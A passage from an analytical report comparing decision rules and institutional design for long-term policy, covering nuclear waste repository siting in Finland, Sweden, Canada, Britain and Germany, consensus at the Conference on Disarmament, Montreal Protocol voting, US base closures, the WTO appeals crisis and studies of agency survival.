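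The last safety review took much longer than planned. Posiva applied for its operating licence on 30 December 2021, and the ministry asked STUK, the regulator, for an opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry later extended the deadline three times, finally to mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. The review was delayed partly because Posiva changed its design while it was under way, according to STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*. Posiva had replaced the clay it originally planned to use, and still had to show how the new clay would perform over at least tens of thousands of years. The government could not grant the licence without a favourable opinion from STUK.

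Posiva described these as "small delays" in its annual report for 2025. STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the original date. Its staff and outside experts had spent over 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The wait looks more like justified delay than deadlock, because STUK could name the evidence it lacked, Posiva was working to supply it, and nobody reopened the choice of site in the meantime.

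The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Before any fuel can go underground, Posiva must finish its commissioning tests and STUK must then confirm in a separate decision that the plant meets the requirements for starting operations, as Mediafax reported. Posiva's chief executive had hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

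The licence covers only fuel from the existing power stations at Olkiluoto and Loviisa. If Finland builds more reactors, their waste will need a new operating licence or a new repository, according to Dagens PS's *Klartecken*, and some of the old questions will arise again.

### Sweden

Sweden started by pressuring the nuclear industry. A 1977 law, usually called the Stipulation Act, barred the owners of new reactors from loading fuel until they had shown how the waste could go to an "absolutely safe" final store. Without a credible plan, newly built reactors would stand idle, at great cost to the companies that had to write the plan. American utilities, by contrast, can keep running their reactors and bill the government for storage. The Swedish companies produced a first design within a year. By 1983 they had developed it into KBS-3, the system of copper canisters, clay and crystalline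 rock that Finland later adopted.

The law was less successful politically. Nobody could clearly meet a standard of absolute safety, and the governing coalition broke up in October 1978 over nuclear power, including whether the companies had met that standard. The next government accepted the plan. The law could make companies design a repository, but it could not make a town accept one. Residents protested against test drilling in one place after another, and the search for a site had collapsed by 1988.

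SKB, the utilities' waste company, began again in 1992 by asking municipalities for permission to study them. Storuman and Malå, two small municipalities in the north, agreed, but their voters rejected further work in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB left both and concentrated on municipalities with nuclear plants nearby. Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which each had one, let it drill.

In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. The geology made the choice easy because, as the Review Board noted, the site near Oskarshamn did not meet the safety standard for the full 100,000 years. Money probably helped to prevent conflict. Shortly before the choice, the nuclear companies had promised to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository.

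The canister then became the main problem. SKB's safety case relies on copper corroding extremely slowly in deep groundwater, which contains almost no oxygen. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, including Gunnar Hultquist and Peter Szakálos, reported experiments in which copper corroded even in oxygen-free water. Other laboratories mostly failed to find enough corrosion to threaten a canister, but the critics were not satisfied. If the critics are right, canisters could fail thousands of years early, when they would be hard to repair.

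In January 2018 the Swedish government received conflicting opinions on the same day. The radiation safety authority recommended approval, while the Land and Environment Court advised against it unless SKB could resolve several doubts about the copper. SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

The government also needed the consent of Östhammar's council, which voted yes by 38 to 7 in October 2020. Swedish law lets the government override a municipality if a project is vital to the country and no better site exists, but no government has used this power for a repository. In practice, Östhammar therefore had a veto for about eighteen years of investigation and review, much longer than Eurajoki did.

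SKB began construction at the surface in January 2025. The safety authority must approve another safety report before SKB can excavate the repository, and SKB doesn't expect to bury fuel until the late 2030s. Sweden is therefore more than a decade behind Finland, although both countries started around the same time and use the same design.

### Canada

In 1998 a Canadian federal panel concluded that deep disposal was, on balance, technically safe but lacked broad public support. A 2002 law then required the nuclear utilities to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which spent three years consulting the public before recommending a repository built in stages. In 2010 the NWMO invited communities to express interest in hosting the repository. Of the 22 that did, 21 passed the first geological screening, according to the Review Board.

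By 2020 the NWMO had narrowed the candidates to two areas, both in Ontario. One was South Bruce, a farming municipality near the large Bruce nuclear power station. The other was near Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario, a region with no reactors. The NWMO promised to build only with the agreement of both the municipality and the First Nation (the indigenous community) whose territory included the site.

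Ignace's council said yes in July 2024, after a poll in which 77% of participants were in favour. South Bruce voted in favour by 51% to 49% in a referendum that October, even though it stood to receive more than C$400 million, compared with C$170 million for Ignace. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation near the Ignace site, voted in November to go ahead with the next stage. Ten days later the NWMO chose the Ignace site.

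Wabigoon Lake has agreed only to more investigation and to a review in which it will decide on the project under its own laws. The NWMO also needs approval under a federal impact assessment, and licences from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission to prepare the site and to build and operate the repository. It hopes to open the repository in the 2040s.

Canada's chosen site is about 40 kilometres outside Ignace, which raises the question of who counts as the host. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is in its territory too, went to court because the Nuclear Waste Management Organization had not treated it as a host. Finland has made nearly every decision it needs, but Canada has only chosen a site, as the United States had done with Yucca Mountain by 2002.

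### Did host consent cause these results?

Finland, Sweden and Canada all had host consent, a rule or promise that a facility is built only where the local community agrees. At first sight, the Review Board's history strongly supports this approach. The table divides the 21 searches by whether those in charge looked for a willing host and shows where each search stood in 2015.

| Approach | Searches | Site chosen and work continuing | Still searching | Stopped or stalled |
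|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for a willing host | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Did not | 13 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

Canada has since chosen a site, which makes it five out of eight. The division is rough. WIPP counts as having a willing host because Carlsbad invited the government in, and one of the 13 is a German commission that proposed a procedure but never searched for a site.

Timing explains part of the gap. Eleven of the 13 searches without a willing host began before 1990, while six of the eight with one began later, when geologists knew more and officials could learn from other countries' failures. Comparing searches within a single country is more informative, because its political system and rocks stay much the same. Sweden and France both failed without consent and then succeeded with it, though a later French attempt to find a willing host in granite failed within two years.

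Consent helps even though it adds a veto player, which Tsebelis's argument implies should make change harder. The likely reason is that a town's veto covers only its own land. When Malå refused, SKB went elsewhere and Sweden's policy of burying its fuel survived. Most countries have enough suitable rock to allow this. After 1987 the United States had only one candidate site, so anyone who blocked it also blocked the policy.

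The veto also has to end at some point. Once Eurajoki had voted and Parliament had ratified, local opponents had no further veto, whereas Nevada could keep trying to block a repository for decades until its allies were in office. Early consent therefore suits a builder more than it suits residents, who have to decide with less evidence. Eurajoki gave up its veto four years before tunnelling began, and Östhammar did so before anyone had excavated the repository there. The Review Board recommended that the final choice of an American site wait for extensive underground investigation, so that a community can consider the results before deciding. That would be fairer, but it would also lengthen the period in which a change of council could stop the project.

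Jobs are one of several other possible explanations for the results. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades, and many of their residents earned a living from them, while Storuman and Malå had no such ties and said no. But Ignace and Carlsbad weren't nuclear towns. Both had depended on declining industries, which suggests that a need for jobs matters more than familiarity with radiation. Nuclear jobs don't guarantee consent either. Kincardine, home of the Bruce station, supported a separate repository there for less radioactive waste, but members of Saugeen Ojibway Nation rejected it in 2020 by 1,058 votes to 170, and the utility dropped the project.

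Trust may also help explain the decisions, especially in Finland. *The Finnish Solution to Final Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes a system with high trust in technology and experts, in which the public had a subordinate role. Finland has got furthest without giving ordinary residents much influence. It is hard to test how much trust contributed, because people tend to credit trust after a project has succeeded. But an organisation can earn some of it. The Review Board found strong trust in Sweden, France and Carlsbad, where those in charge had based staff in the community.

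Political structure also matters. Nordic municipalities had strong powers long before anyone proposed burying nuclear waste there, so a local veto seemed normal. Federal countries have a harder time because a state or province can oppose both the town and the national government. Canada is a federation and still chose a site, but Ontario did not fight the NWMO as Nevada fought the US federal government.

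Agreement among political parties may also have helped Finland. Its environment minister, Sari Multala, said in August 2026 that every party in the government strongly supported nuclear power, according to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026). But Sweden's parties fought over nuclear power for decades and its waste programme continued through many changes of government, which weakens this explanation. In both countries, the utilities run the programme and a waste fund pays for it, so neither programme depends on a yearly vote like the one that stopped Yucca Mountain.

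There are too few cases to separate these causes, and Finland and Sweden aren't fully independent, since they share a design, a type of rock and a tradition of strong municipalities. The evidence on each case also has problems. The Review Board warned that official records can be missing or less than candid, and that researchers often cannot rule out other accounts of people's motives. In its earlier *Experience Gained From Programs to Manage High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), the Board found stepwise decision-making hard to fault in theory but was unsure whether it overcame local opposition any better than older methods.

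Host consent probably contributed, mainly because it let SKB and the NWMO leave places that refused before a dispute could spread to the whole programme. Switzerland will be a useful test of whether host consent is necessary. Its 2003 nuclear law abolished the cantons' veto, after voters in the canton of Nidwalden had twice blocked a repository for less radioactive waste. The federal government and parliament now have the final say, subject to a possible national referendum. If the site proposed in 2022 goes ahead, Switzerland will have succeeded by removing the local veto.

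### Cumbria and Gorleben

Consent is not enough. Japan began asking for volunteers in 2002, and the mayor of the only town to come forward before 2015 lost office over it. A few other municipalities have accepted preliminary surveys since 2020, but none has agreed to host a repository. The British case is closer to the successful ones. In 2008 the government invited communities to discuss hosting a repository, and the Cumbrian boroughs of Copeland and Allerdale responded, along with the county council above them. Copeland contains Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear site. In a 2012 poll, 68% of residents in Copeland and 53% across Cumbria supported moving to the next stage.

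The rules required agreement from both levels of local government. On 30 January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, which ended the search because no other area in the country had volunteered. County councillors worried about the geology and the reputation of the Lake District. They also wanted a right to withdraw written into law, which the government had not yet provided.

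Cumbria, much like Eurajoki and Östhammar, had nuclear jobs, majority support and a veto. The main difference was that more bodies had to agree in Cumbria. If the boroughs' consent had been enough, the search would have continued, but many people elsewhere in the county would have felt that Copeland had decided for them. West Virginia's governor faced the reverse in 2026, when the state volunteered and the people near the quarry objected. A rule that requires the host's consent therefore has to define the host, and a wider definition protects more people but makes agreement less likely.

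Britain started again with a new process, which still depends on local consent. Lincolnshire joined it but withdrew in 2025, leaving two areas on the Cumbrian coast. The county council that refused in 2013 was replaced in 2023 as part of a general reorganisation of local government.

Germany went much further without consent. In 1977 the government of Lower Saxony named a salt dome at Gorleben, a village close to the border with East Germany, as the site for a nuclear complex. It never published a convincing comparison with other sites, which damaged the project more than any single finding about the salt. Protests lasted over thirty years, and federal and state governments of different parties worked against each other for much of that time. Germany spent more than €1.5 billion exploring the dome.

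In 2013 the main parties agreed on a law that stopped work at Gorleben and began a new national search. A second law in 2017 set out the criteria and three phases, with a vote in the federal parliament at the end of each. The search started from a "white map", with no region ruled in or out in advance. In 2020 the federal waste company published a first list of 90 areas covering 54% of the country. The company excluded Gorleben, citing geological reasons.

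The restart removed the largest source of distrust, since the company applied the same published rules to Gorleben as to everywhere else. Towns have no veto, and regional conferences can ask for a decision to be re-examined but cannot refuse a site. The restart has taken time, and the government has already given up the law's original target date for choosing a site. It is too early to tell whether residents will accept the result, because people in most of the listed places have so far had little reason to object.

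### Ten European programmes compared

Dekker and van Est (2025), in *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance*, compared how ten European countries, including Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom, make decisions, involve the public, produce knowledge and pay for waste management. They concluded that no universal blueprint exists, because an approach that succeeds in one country is hard to copy in another with a different history and political culture. Their clearest example is Finland, where minimal public participation worked because people trusted the nuclear industry and the siting process was voluntary. A country without that trust would probably get a worse result from the same procedure.

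All ten countries have adopted some form of stepwise decision-making with public participation, usually set down in law or policy. Dekker and van Est call this a promising strategy, and it may well be, but their comparison cannot show that it works. The countries' results range from an operating licence in Finland to stalled searches in Italy and Spain, so something else must account for the difference. The two researchers acknowledge that effectiveness is difficult to assess because most of the programmes are unfinished, and that what counts as adequate varies with the country and the stage it has reached.

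There is evidence that agreeing on a procedure in advance can calm arguments over how to decide, even when people still disagree about the decision itself. It helps less when parties use the issue against each other, as happened in Germany and Spain. Scheduling a step very far in the future may also do harm. The Netherlands planned to choose its site around 2100, which gave nobody a reason to act sooner, and it is now revising that approach.

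Countries can also draw opposite rules from the same principle. France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands require that people be able to retrieve the waste until the repository closes, while the United Kingdom does not, and Dekker and van Est found that all five justify their position as a way to spare future generations a burden. Finland took a middle course. Its 2015 construction licence required Posiva to analyse how the fuel could be retrieved before applying for an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository*. Digging up canisters from a closed repository would be slow and expensive, so retrieval becomes less useful the later a country discovers a mistake.

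## Which decision rules let a divided body act?

Cumbria's search for a repository would have survived the 2013 votes if it had needed only two of the three councils to agree. Decision rules for a divided body fall into three main types. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects. Under supermajority voting, it needs a fixed share of the votes, often two-thirds. Under the third type, a proposal takes effect unless enough members reject it.

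| Rule | Steps | Default outcome | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Members negotiate a text, the chair asks for objections, and the text passes if nobody objects | Existing policy continues | Members who are content with existing policy |
| Two-thirds vote | Members negotiate, and vote if the talks fail | Existing policy continues | Members whose votes can complete the two-thirds |
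| Adoption unless rejected | Somebody drafts a proposal, and members have a chance to reject it | The proposal takes effect | Whoever drafts the proposal |

In the earlier 0–100 example, a two-thirds vote would have the same effect as removing the third player's veto. Real bodies are more complicated, partly because a member who loses a vote can sometimes ignore the result.

### Consensus at the Conference on Disarmament

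The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, is the world's only standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its 65 members include every state that has nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026). Under Rule 18 of its procedures, as published by the UN, the Conference "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus."

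Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two UN disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), explains that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text and putting its reservations on record. A state blocks the text only by formally objecting.

At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a single member can block progress at several stages. Each year the members must agree on an agenda, then on a programme of work that settles what they will negotiate, and then on the substance. In May 2009 they adopted a programme that included talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons). Pakistan then refused to agree to the practical arrangements, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. A ban on new production would have left Pakistan with a smaller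 stock than India, so having no treaty suited it better than any treaty the others were likely to offer.

Pakistan is one obstacle, and disagreement over where to start is another. Some members want to begin with fissile material, others with a convention abolishing nuclear weapons or with guarantees for states without them. Ebo and Prizeman noted that the rule lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. A single objection may therefore conceal several more, which makes it hard to know what would happen if that delegation gave way.

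The last treaty the Conference negotiated was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. India objected to the final text, so the Conference could not adopt it. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it 158 to 3. Australia and Russia both insisted that this must not become a precedent.

In the three decades since, the Conference has mostly discussed what it might negotiate. In March 2022 its members formally recognised their "longstanding impasse" in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Later that year they could not agree on a normal account of their own session, and the final report left out the agenda, the observers and the documents, according to the UN's *General Assembly* (2022). In the same document, the Conference's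 president complained that consensus had become an easy way to use a veto. In 2024 UN Secretary-General Guterres told the members that the Conference was failing in its objectives and needed urgent reform (*Secretary-General Urges Conference on Disarmament to Move Humanity Closer to Peace*).

The next year was busier, with 29 formal plenary meetings and five "subsidiary bodies", groups that discuss the agenda without negotiating treaties (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). The Conference received 32 requests from non-members to take part but could agree on only 16.

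The Conference on Disarmament adopted an agenda for 2026 with the same eight items as in 2025. In January, the head of the UN's Geneva office expressed hope that members would re-establish the subsidiary bodies within the week (UN Geneva, 2026). Mongolia, the year's first president, held more than 20 bilateral meetings and ten rounds of informal consultations. Its term ended in February without consensus on the year's work, according to *Mongolia Contributes to Global Security* (Федорова, 2026).

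Presidencies of the Conference on Disarmament last only four working weeks, and its programme of work has to be agreed afresh every year, so any momentum a president builds is easily lost. An earlier president's paper on reviving the Conference, described by Reaching Critical Will, suggested longer presidencies, longer programmes of work and a discussion of the consensus rule. Longer programmes look the most useful, since an objector could no longer end agreed work by waiting for the year to end, but adopting any of these proposals would itself require consensus.

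### The defence of consensus

Pakistan held the last presidency of 2026, and its ambassador, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, defended the Conference in his opening speech in August. He said that a bus is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination, and that the same body had negotiated major treaties under essentially the same rules. He added that the Conference brings together all militarily significant states and would be hard to rebuild, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

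Pakistan has an obvious interest in this view, but he is right that a rule which hasn't changed cannot alone explain why the treaties stopped. The rule sets how much disagreement it takes to stop a body, and at the Conference one state's disagreement is enough. Other forums kept producing texts in those years because they could vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

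It is harder to show that texts adopted by vote restrain anybody, and the test-ban treaty is the best evidence for the defenders of consensus. The General Assembly adopted it by vote in 1996 despite India's objection, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. India has not signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified.

In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and France said afterwards that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon. So far it binds only states without nuclear weapons, though it may gradually make the weapons less acceptable, as its supporters hope.

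Ebo and Prizeman suggested that the decision rule should depend on the treaty's subject. A treaty that limits which weapons armies may use can gain wide support without every military power, but one that takes weapons away from particular states needs the support of those states. They also proposed requiring consensus for substantive outcomes but perhaps not for procedure. This seems a good compromise, because each state could still refuse the final treaty but could not stop the others from starting to write one.

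Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, show that consensus can keep military powers involved but delay binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, backed negotiating an instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference in November agreed only that experts would "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both countries remain part of the process, but it will not bind them during those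 two years.

### Two-thirds votes under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every UN member state has joined. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they gave the parties a quick procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening controls on substances already listed.

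A party proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting, drawing on the treaty's regular scientific assessments. The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. No parliament has to ratify it. A government that cannot accept the result can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it cannot opt out of a single adjustment.

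The double majority dates from 1990. The original text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the industrial countries that used most of them. Developing countries, whose consumption was expected to grow, obtained a separate majority requirement for their own group instead. Any coalition large enough to deny a majority in either group can therefore block a decision, but no single country can.

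Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which is slower. The parties can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustment, which replaced a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added further chemicals, took effect in August 1992. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

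The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted all their adjustments by consensus and have never needed the two-thirds vote available to them. The option to vote probably helps anyway, because a government that expects to lose has reason to bargain for a longer deadline or more money while the others still want its agreement. If outvoted, it would have a legal duty to comply, which it accepted when it joined. The threat of a vote is much weaker at nuclear non-proliferation review conferences, where an outvoted nuclear power could ignore a declaration. These conferences may also decide by a two-thirds vote but never have. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reported that they failed to agree again in 2026.

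Sceptics reply that the ozone treaty was easy because CFCs turned out to be cheap to replace. This is a strong objection. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the benefits to the United States alone would be more than a hundred times the costs. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before the treaty had entered into force. If countries had still badly needed CFCs, no voting rule could have made them give the chemicals up on the treaty's timetable.

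Some substitutes for CFCs were not yet available when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Companies had slowed their research earlier in the decade, when regulation seemed unlikely, and invested heavily once governments committed to cuts. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent found they could use water or skip the cleaning. The treaty therefore helped make the substitutes cheap, and each discovery made the next adjustment to the treaty easier to accept.

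Methyl bromide, a pesticide, was subject to the same rules but had worse substitutes. In 1997 the parties adjusted the developed countries' phase-out date to 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said nothing else worked as well. The United States requested large "critical use" exemptions, and the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle the first of them. American exemptions continued until 2016, but the treaty still ended nearly all of this use about a decade after the deadline.

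Cheap substitutes and funding from richer countries to poorer ones explain most of the willingness to act. The adjustment rule explains why that willingness became law within months, binding on all parties at once. The rule would do much less for a hazard where the parties disagree about the goal itself.

### Closing American military bases

A member of Congress may agree that the country has too many military bases and still fight to keep one in their own district or state. A 1977 law gave such members time to organise by requiring the Department of Defense to notify Congress and study the effects before closing a large base. The department then closed no major bases for about a decade.

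In 1988 Congress tried a rule under which closures take effect unless somebody stops them. From 1991 the procedure had four main steps:

1. The Secretary of Defense publishes a list of closures based on published criteria and a plan for the size of the armed forces.
2. An independent commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, holds hearings and can change the list where the secretary departed substantially from the plan or criteria.
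3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. A rejected list can go back to the commission once.
4. An accepted list takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution disapproving all of it within 45 days.

Neither the president nor Congress can remove individual bases from the list, so members cannot trade protection for one another's districts. The president can veto a resolution of disapproval and has just approved the list, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. This shifts power to the secretary and the commission. In 2005, the commission removed a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine from the Pentagon's list.

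All five base-closure lists, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, took effect, closing about 120 major bases and many smaller sites. Opponents in the House forced a vote on the first list in 1989 and lost 381 to 43. They lost the vote on the last list 324 to 85. Members from the affected districts could vote against a list, and tell their constituents they had, without any risk of stopping it.

Nevada was outvoted just as heavily over Yucca Mountain, yet it won. One difference is that Congress authorised each round of base closures before anyone knew which places would lose, whereas in 1987 it chose Nevada by name. Another is that the law required the Defense Department to finish the closures within six years, so local opponents had few elections in which to reverse the decision, while Nevada had more than two decades to do so.

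One weakness of the rule was that it covered only lists within an authorised round. Starting a new round takes an ordinary law, and if Congress doesn't pass one, there is no round. The 1995 round damaged the trust needed to pass such a law. President Bill Clinton accepted the list but promised to keep many of the jobs at two large air force depots, in California and Texas, by having private companies take over the work on the same sites. Republicans accused him of rescuing bases in states he needed for re-election, and Congress refused another round until it authorised the one for 2005.

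The Government Accountability Office found that the one-time costs of that round rose from the department's forecast of $21 billion to about $35 billion, largely because of new construction, while the expected net savings over 20 years fell from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. Congress has authorised no round since, although the department asked for one repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, estimating that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus. Members questioned that figure and pointed to the costs of 2005. The feature that made each round effective also gave them a reason not to start another, because they knew that a new commission might choose their own districts and that they would then have almost no way to stop it.

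### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applied a stronger version of the same idea to disputes between its members. Under the trade agreement it replaced in 1995, a ruling needed consensus, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the country that won, agree to reject it, which has never happened. This change moved power from the losing country to the people who wrote the rulings. In exchange for near-automatic adoption, governments obtained a right of appeal to a permanent Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom heard each case.

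WTO members still chose the Appellate Body's judges by consensus. The United States had complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that the body missed its deadlines and invented obligations that no government had accepted. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. Terms lasted four years and could be renewed once, so the United States only had to wait for them to expire. By December 2019 a single judge remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that judge's term ended in November 2020.

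A losing government could then block a ruling again, this time by appealing it. A ruling under appeal cannot be adopted until the appeal is over, and an appeal cannot finish while the appeal body has no members. Indonesia appealed a 2022 panel ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States appealed rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

About 130 members have asked, month after month, to start filling the seats, and the United States has refused more than 80 times. More than 50 members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but this doesn't help in disputes with the United States. Some of the American complaints were reasonable, and other governments shared a few of them. Even so, one country disabled the system though it could not have outvoted the other members. Removing vetoes over decisions leaves a large gap if members can still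 veto the appointment of the people who make them. The drafters could have closed this gap by letting those people stay until their successors took over, or by allowing a vote on appointments after a fixed delay.

### EU votes without a majority

The European Union's rule for approving genetically modified crops produces a decision even when member states deadlock, but problems arise afterward. When a company wants to sell a crop, the EU's food safety agency assesses it and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. National officials vote on the draft. Approval takes a qualified majority, meaning 55% of member states with 65% of the population, and rejection takes the same. If neither side reaches it, the draft goes to an appeal committee. If that committee also fails to reach a qualified majority, the Commission decides.

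EU member states have almost always failed to agree on genetically modified crops. This suits many governments, because a minister who abstains avoids offending farmers or environmental groups at home and can blame the Commission for the outcome. The Commission then makes the final decision but has to defend it alone.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, went through the same procedure in 2023. The food safety agency had found no critical concern that would prevent renewal, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015. France and Germany, which together have about a third of the EU's population, abstained. Neither committee reached a qualified majority, and the existing approval was due to expire in December, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. This avoided deadlock in the narrow sense, but very few governments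 were willing to defend the disputed decision.

In 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had already objected to this role, saying it was not right to force the Commission to decide when governments could not. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing how each country voted, which would have made it harder for governments to avoid responsibility. The proposal never became law, and the governments that benefit from the present arrangement had little reason to support it.

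The Commission can also stall. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed letting farmers grow a maize called 1507, and only five supported it. The opponents still fell short of a qualified majority because large countries such as Germany abstained. The rules then in force required the Commission to approve the crop, but approving it over the objections of 19 governments would have been hard to defend, and the Commission never did. In 2015 the EU instead allowed each country to ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did so for all or part of their land. This worked because growing a maize can be legal in Spain and illegal in France, but it would not work for a hazard that crosses borders.

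## Does independence protect a long-term body?

The World Trade Organization's appeal judges could rule against any government, but one government shut down their court by blocking the appointment of new judges. The judges' independence in making decisions did not extend to appointments. A body's independence has four parts, each of which can prevent or cause deadlock: who appoints and removes its members, who controls its money, where it gets its expertise, and whether it decides or only advises.

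### The four parts of independence

Members who cannot be removed over their decisions can make an unpopular one and stand by it after an election. But a protected member who disagrees with the others can block decisions, and nobody can replace that member until the term ends. Seats can also stay empty if several people must agree on each appointment.

A body with its own income can keep working when the government withholds funding, which the Department of Energy could not do at Yucca Mountain. The same independence also lets it continue with a bad plan, because nobody can use the budget to make it reconsider.

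Independent expertise helps when the two sides don't trust each other's figures. New Mexico's scientists gave residents near WIPP advice that didn't come from the department that wanted to build it. Experts can also prolong a dispute, as Sweden's safety authority and environmental court did when they disagreed about the copper canisters.

An advisory body can't block a project, but politicians can ignore its advice. A body with the power to decide can act when politicians would rather wait. But if a project also needs approval from others, that body is one more that can stop it. Finland accepted that risk when it let STUK, its nuclear safety regulator, hold up the operating licence.

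These parts of independence depend on one another. The scientists in New Mexico were free to criticise the Department of Energy but could not continue their work without its money.

### Do independent agencies live longer?

The best evidence on American agencies comes from political scientist David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which used the government's official manual to trace 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding purely advisory commissions. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government closed it outright or changed its name, location and functions together. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had been terminated, which is 59% (the article itself gives 62%).

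Politics was a large part of the reason. In any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to be terminated if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders then controlled neither branch.

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked whether agencies lasted longer if Congress had limited the president's control over them. He used a statistical model of survival time to compare 416 agencies, allowing for each agency's type of work, its size, whether it was meant to be temporary, and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when the agency began.

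| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal budget review by the White House | Close to 60% | 20% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35% | 25% |

Agencies also lasted longer if Congress had created them by law or had limited how many of their leaders could come from one party. But agencies run by a commission did not last as long as those run by a single administrator, unless the commission also had protections of this kind.

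The result for fixed terms is the weakest of these and met only a lenient test of statistical significance. The result for budget review looks much stronger but has a flaw that Lewis partly acknowledged. Some agencies gained their exemption after they began, and he could not tell which. An agency that survives for thirty years has more time to win an exemption than one that closes after five, so some of the gap may exist because agencies that survived longer were more likely to gain independence. The 50-year figures are also projections, since only agencies from the first two years of the data could have reached that age.

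Even if the effect is real, it is protection from presidents. Lewis thought independence worked by keeping agencies close to what Congress wanted, which gave Congress less reason to close them. That would be little help to a body whose main threat is Congress. In 1982, Congress created a waste office inside the Department of Energy. The office closed in 2010, when the president and Congress were of the same party and the law that created it was still in force.

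International bodies often end too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ended. Members had replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58, and merged 40 into other organisations. She counted another 48 as ended because they had been inactive for more than ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

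The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within two decades of founding. These figures understate an organisation's expected lifespan because they leave out the survivors. Organisations with worldwide membership or broad tasks survived better than regional or narrow ones, and technical bodies survived better than security ones. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study does not test independence. She considered whether larger budgets or majority voting might help an organisation last, but judged that nobody could compare these reliably across two centuries.

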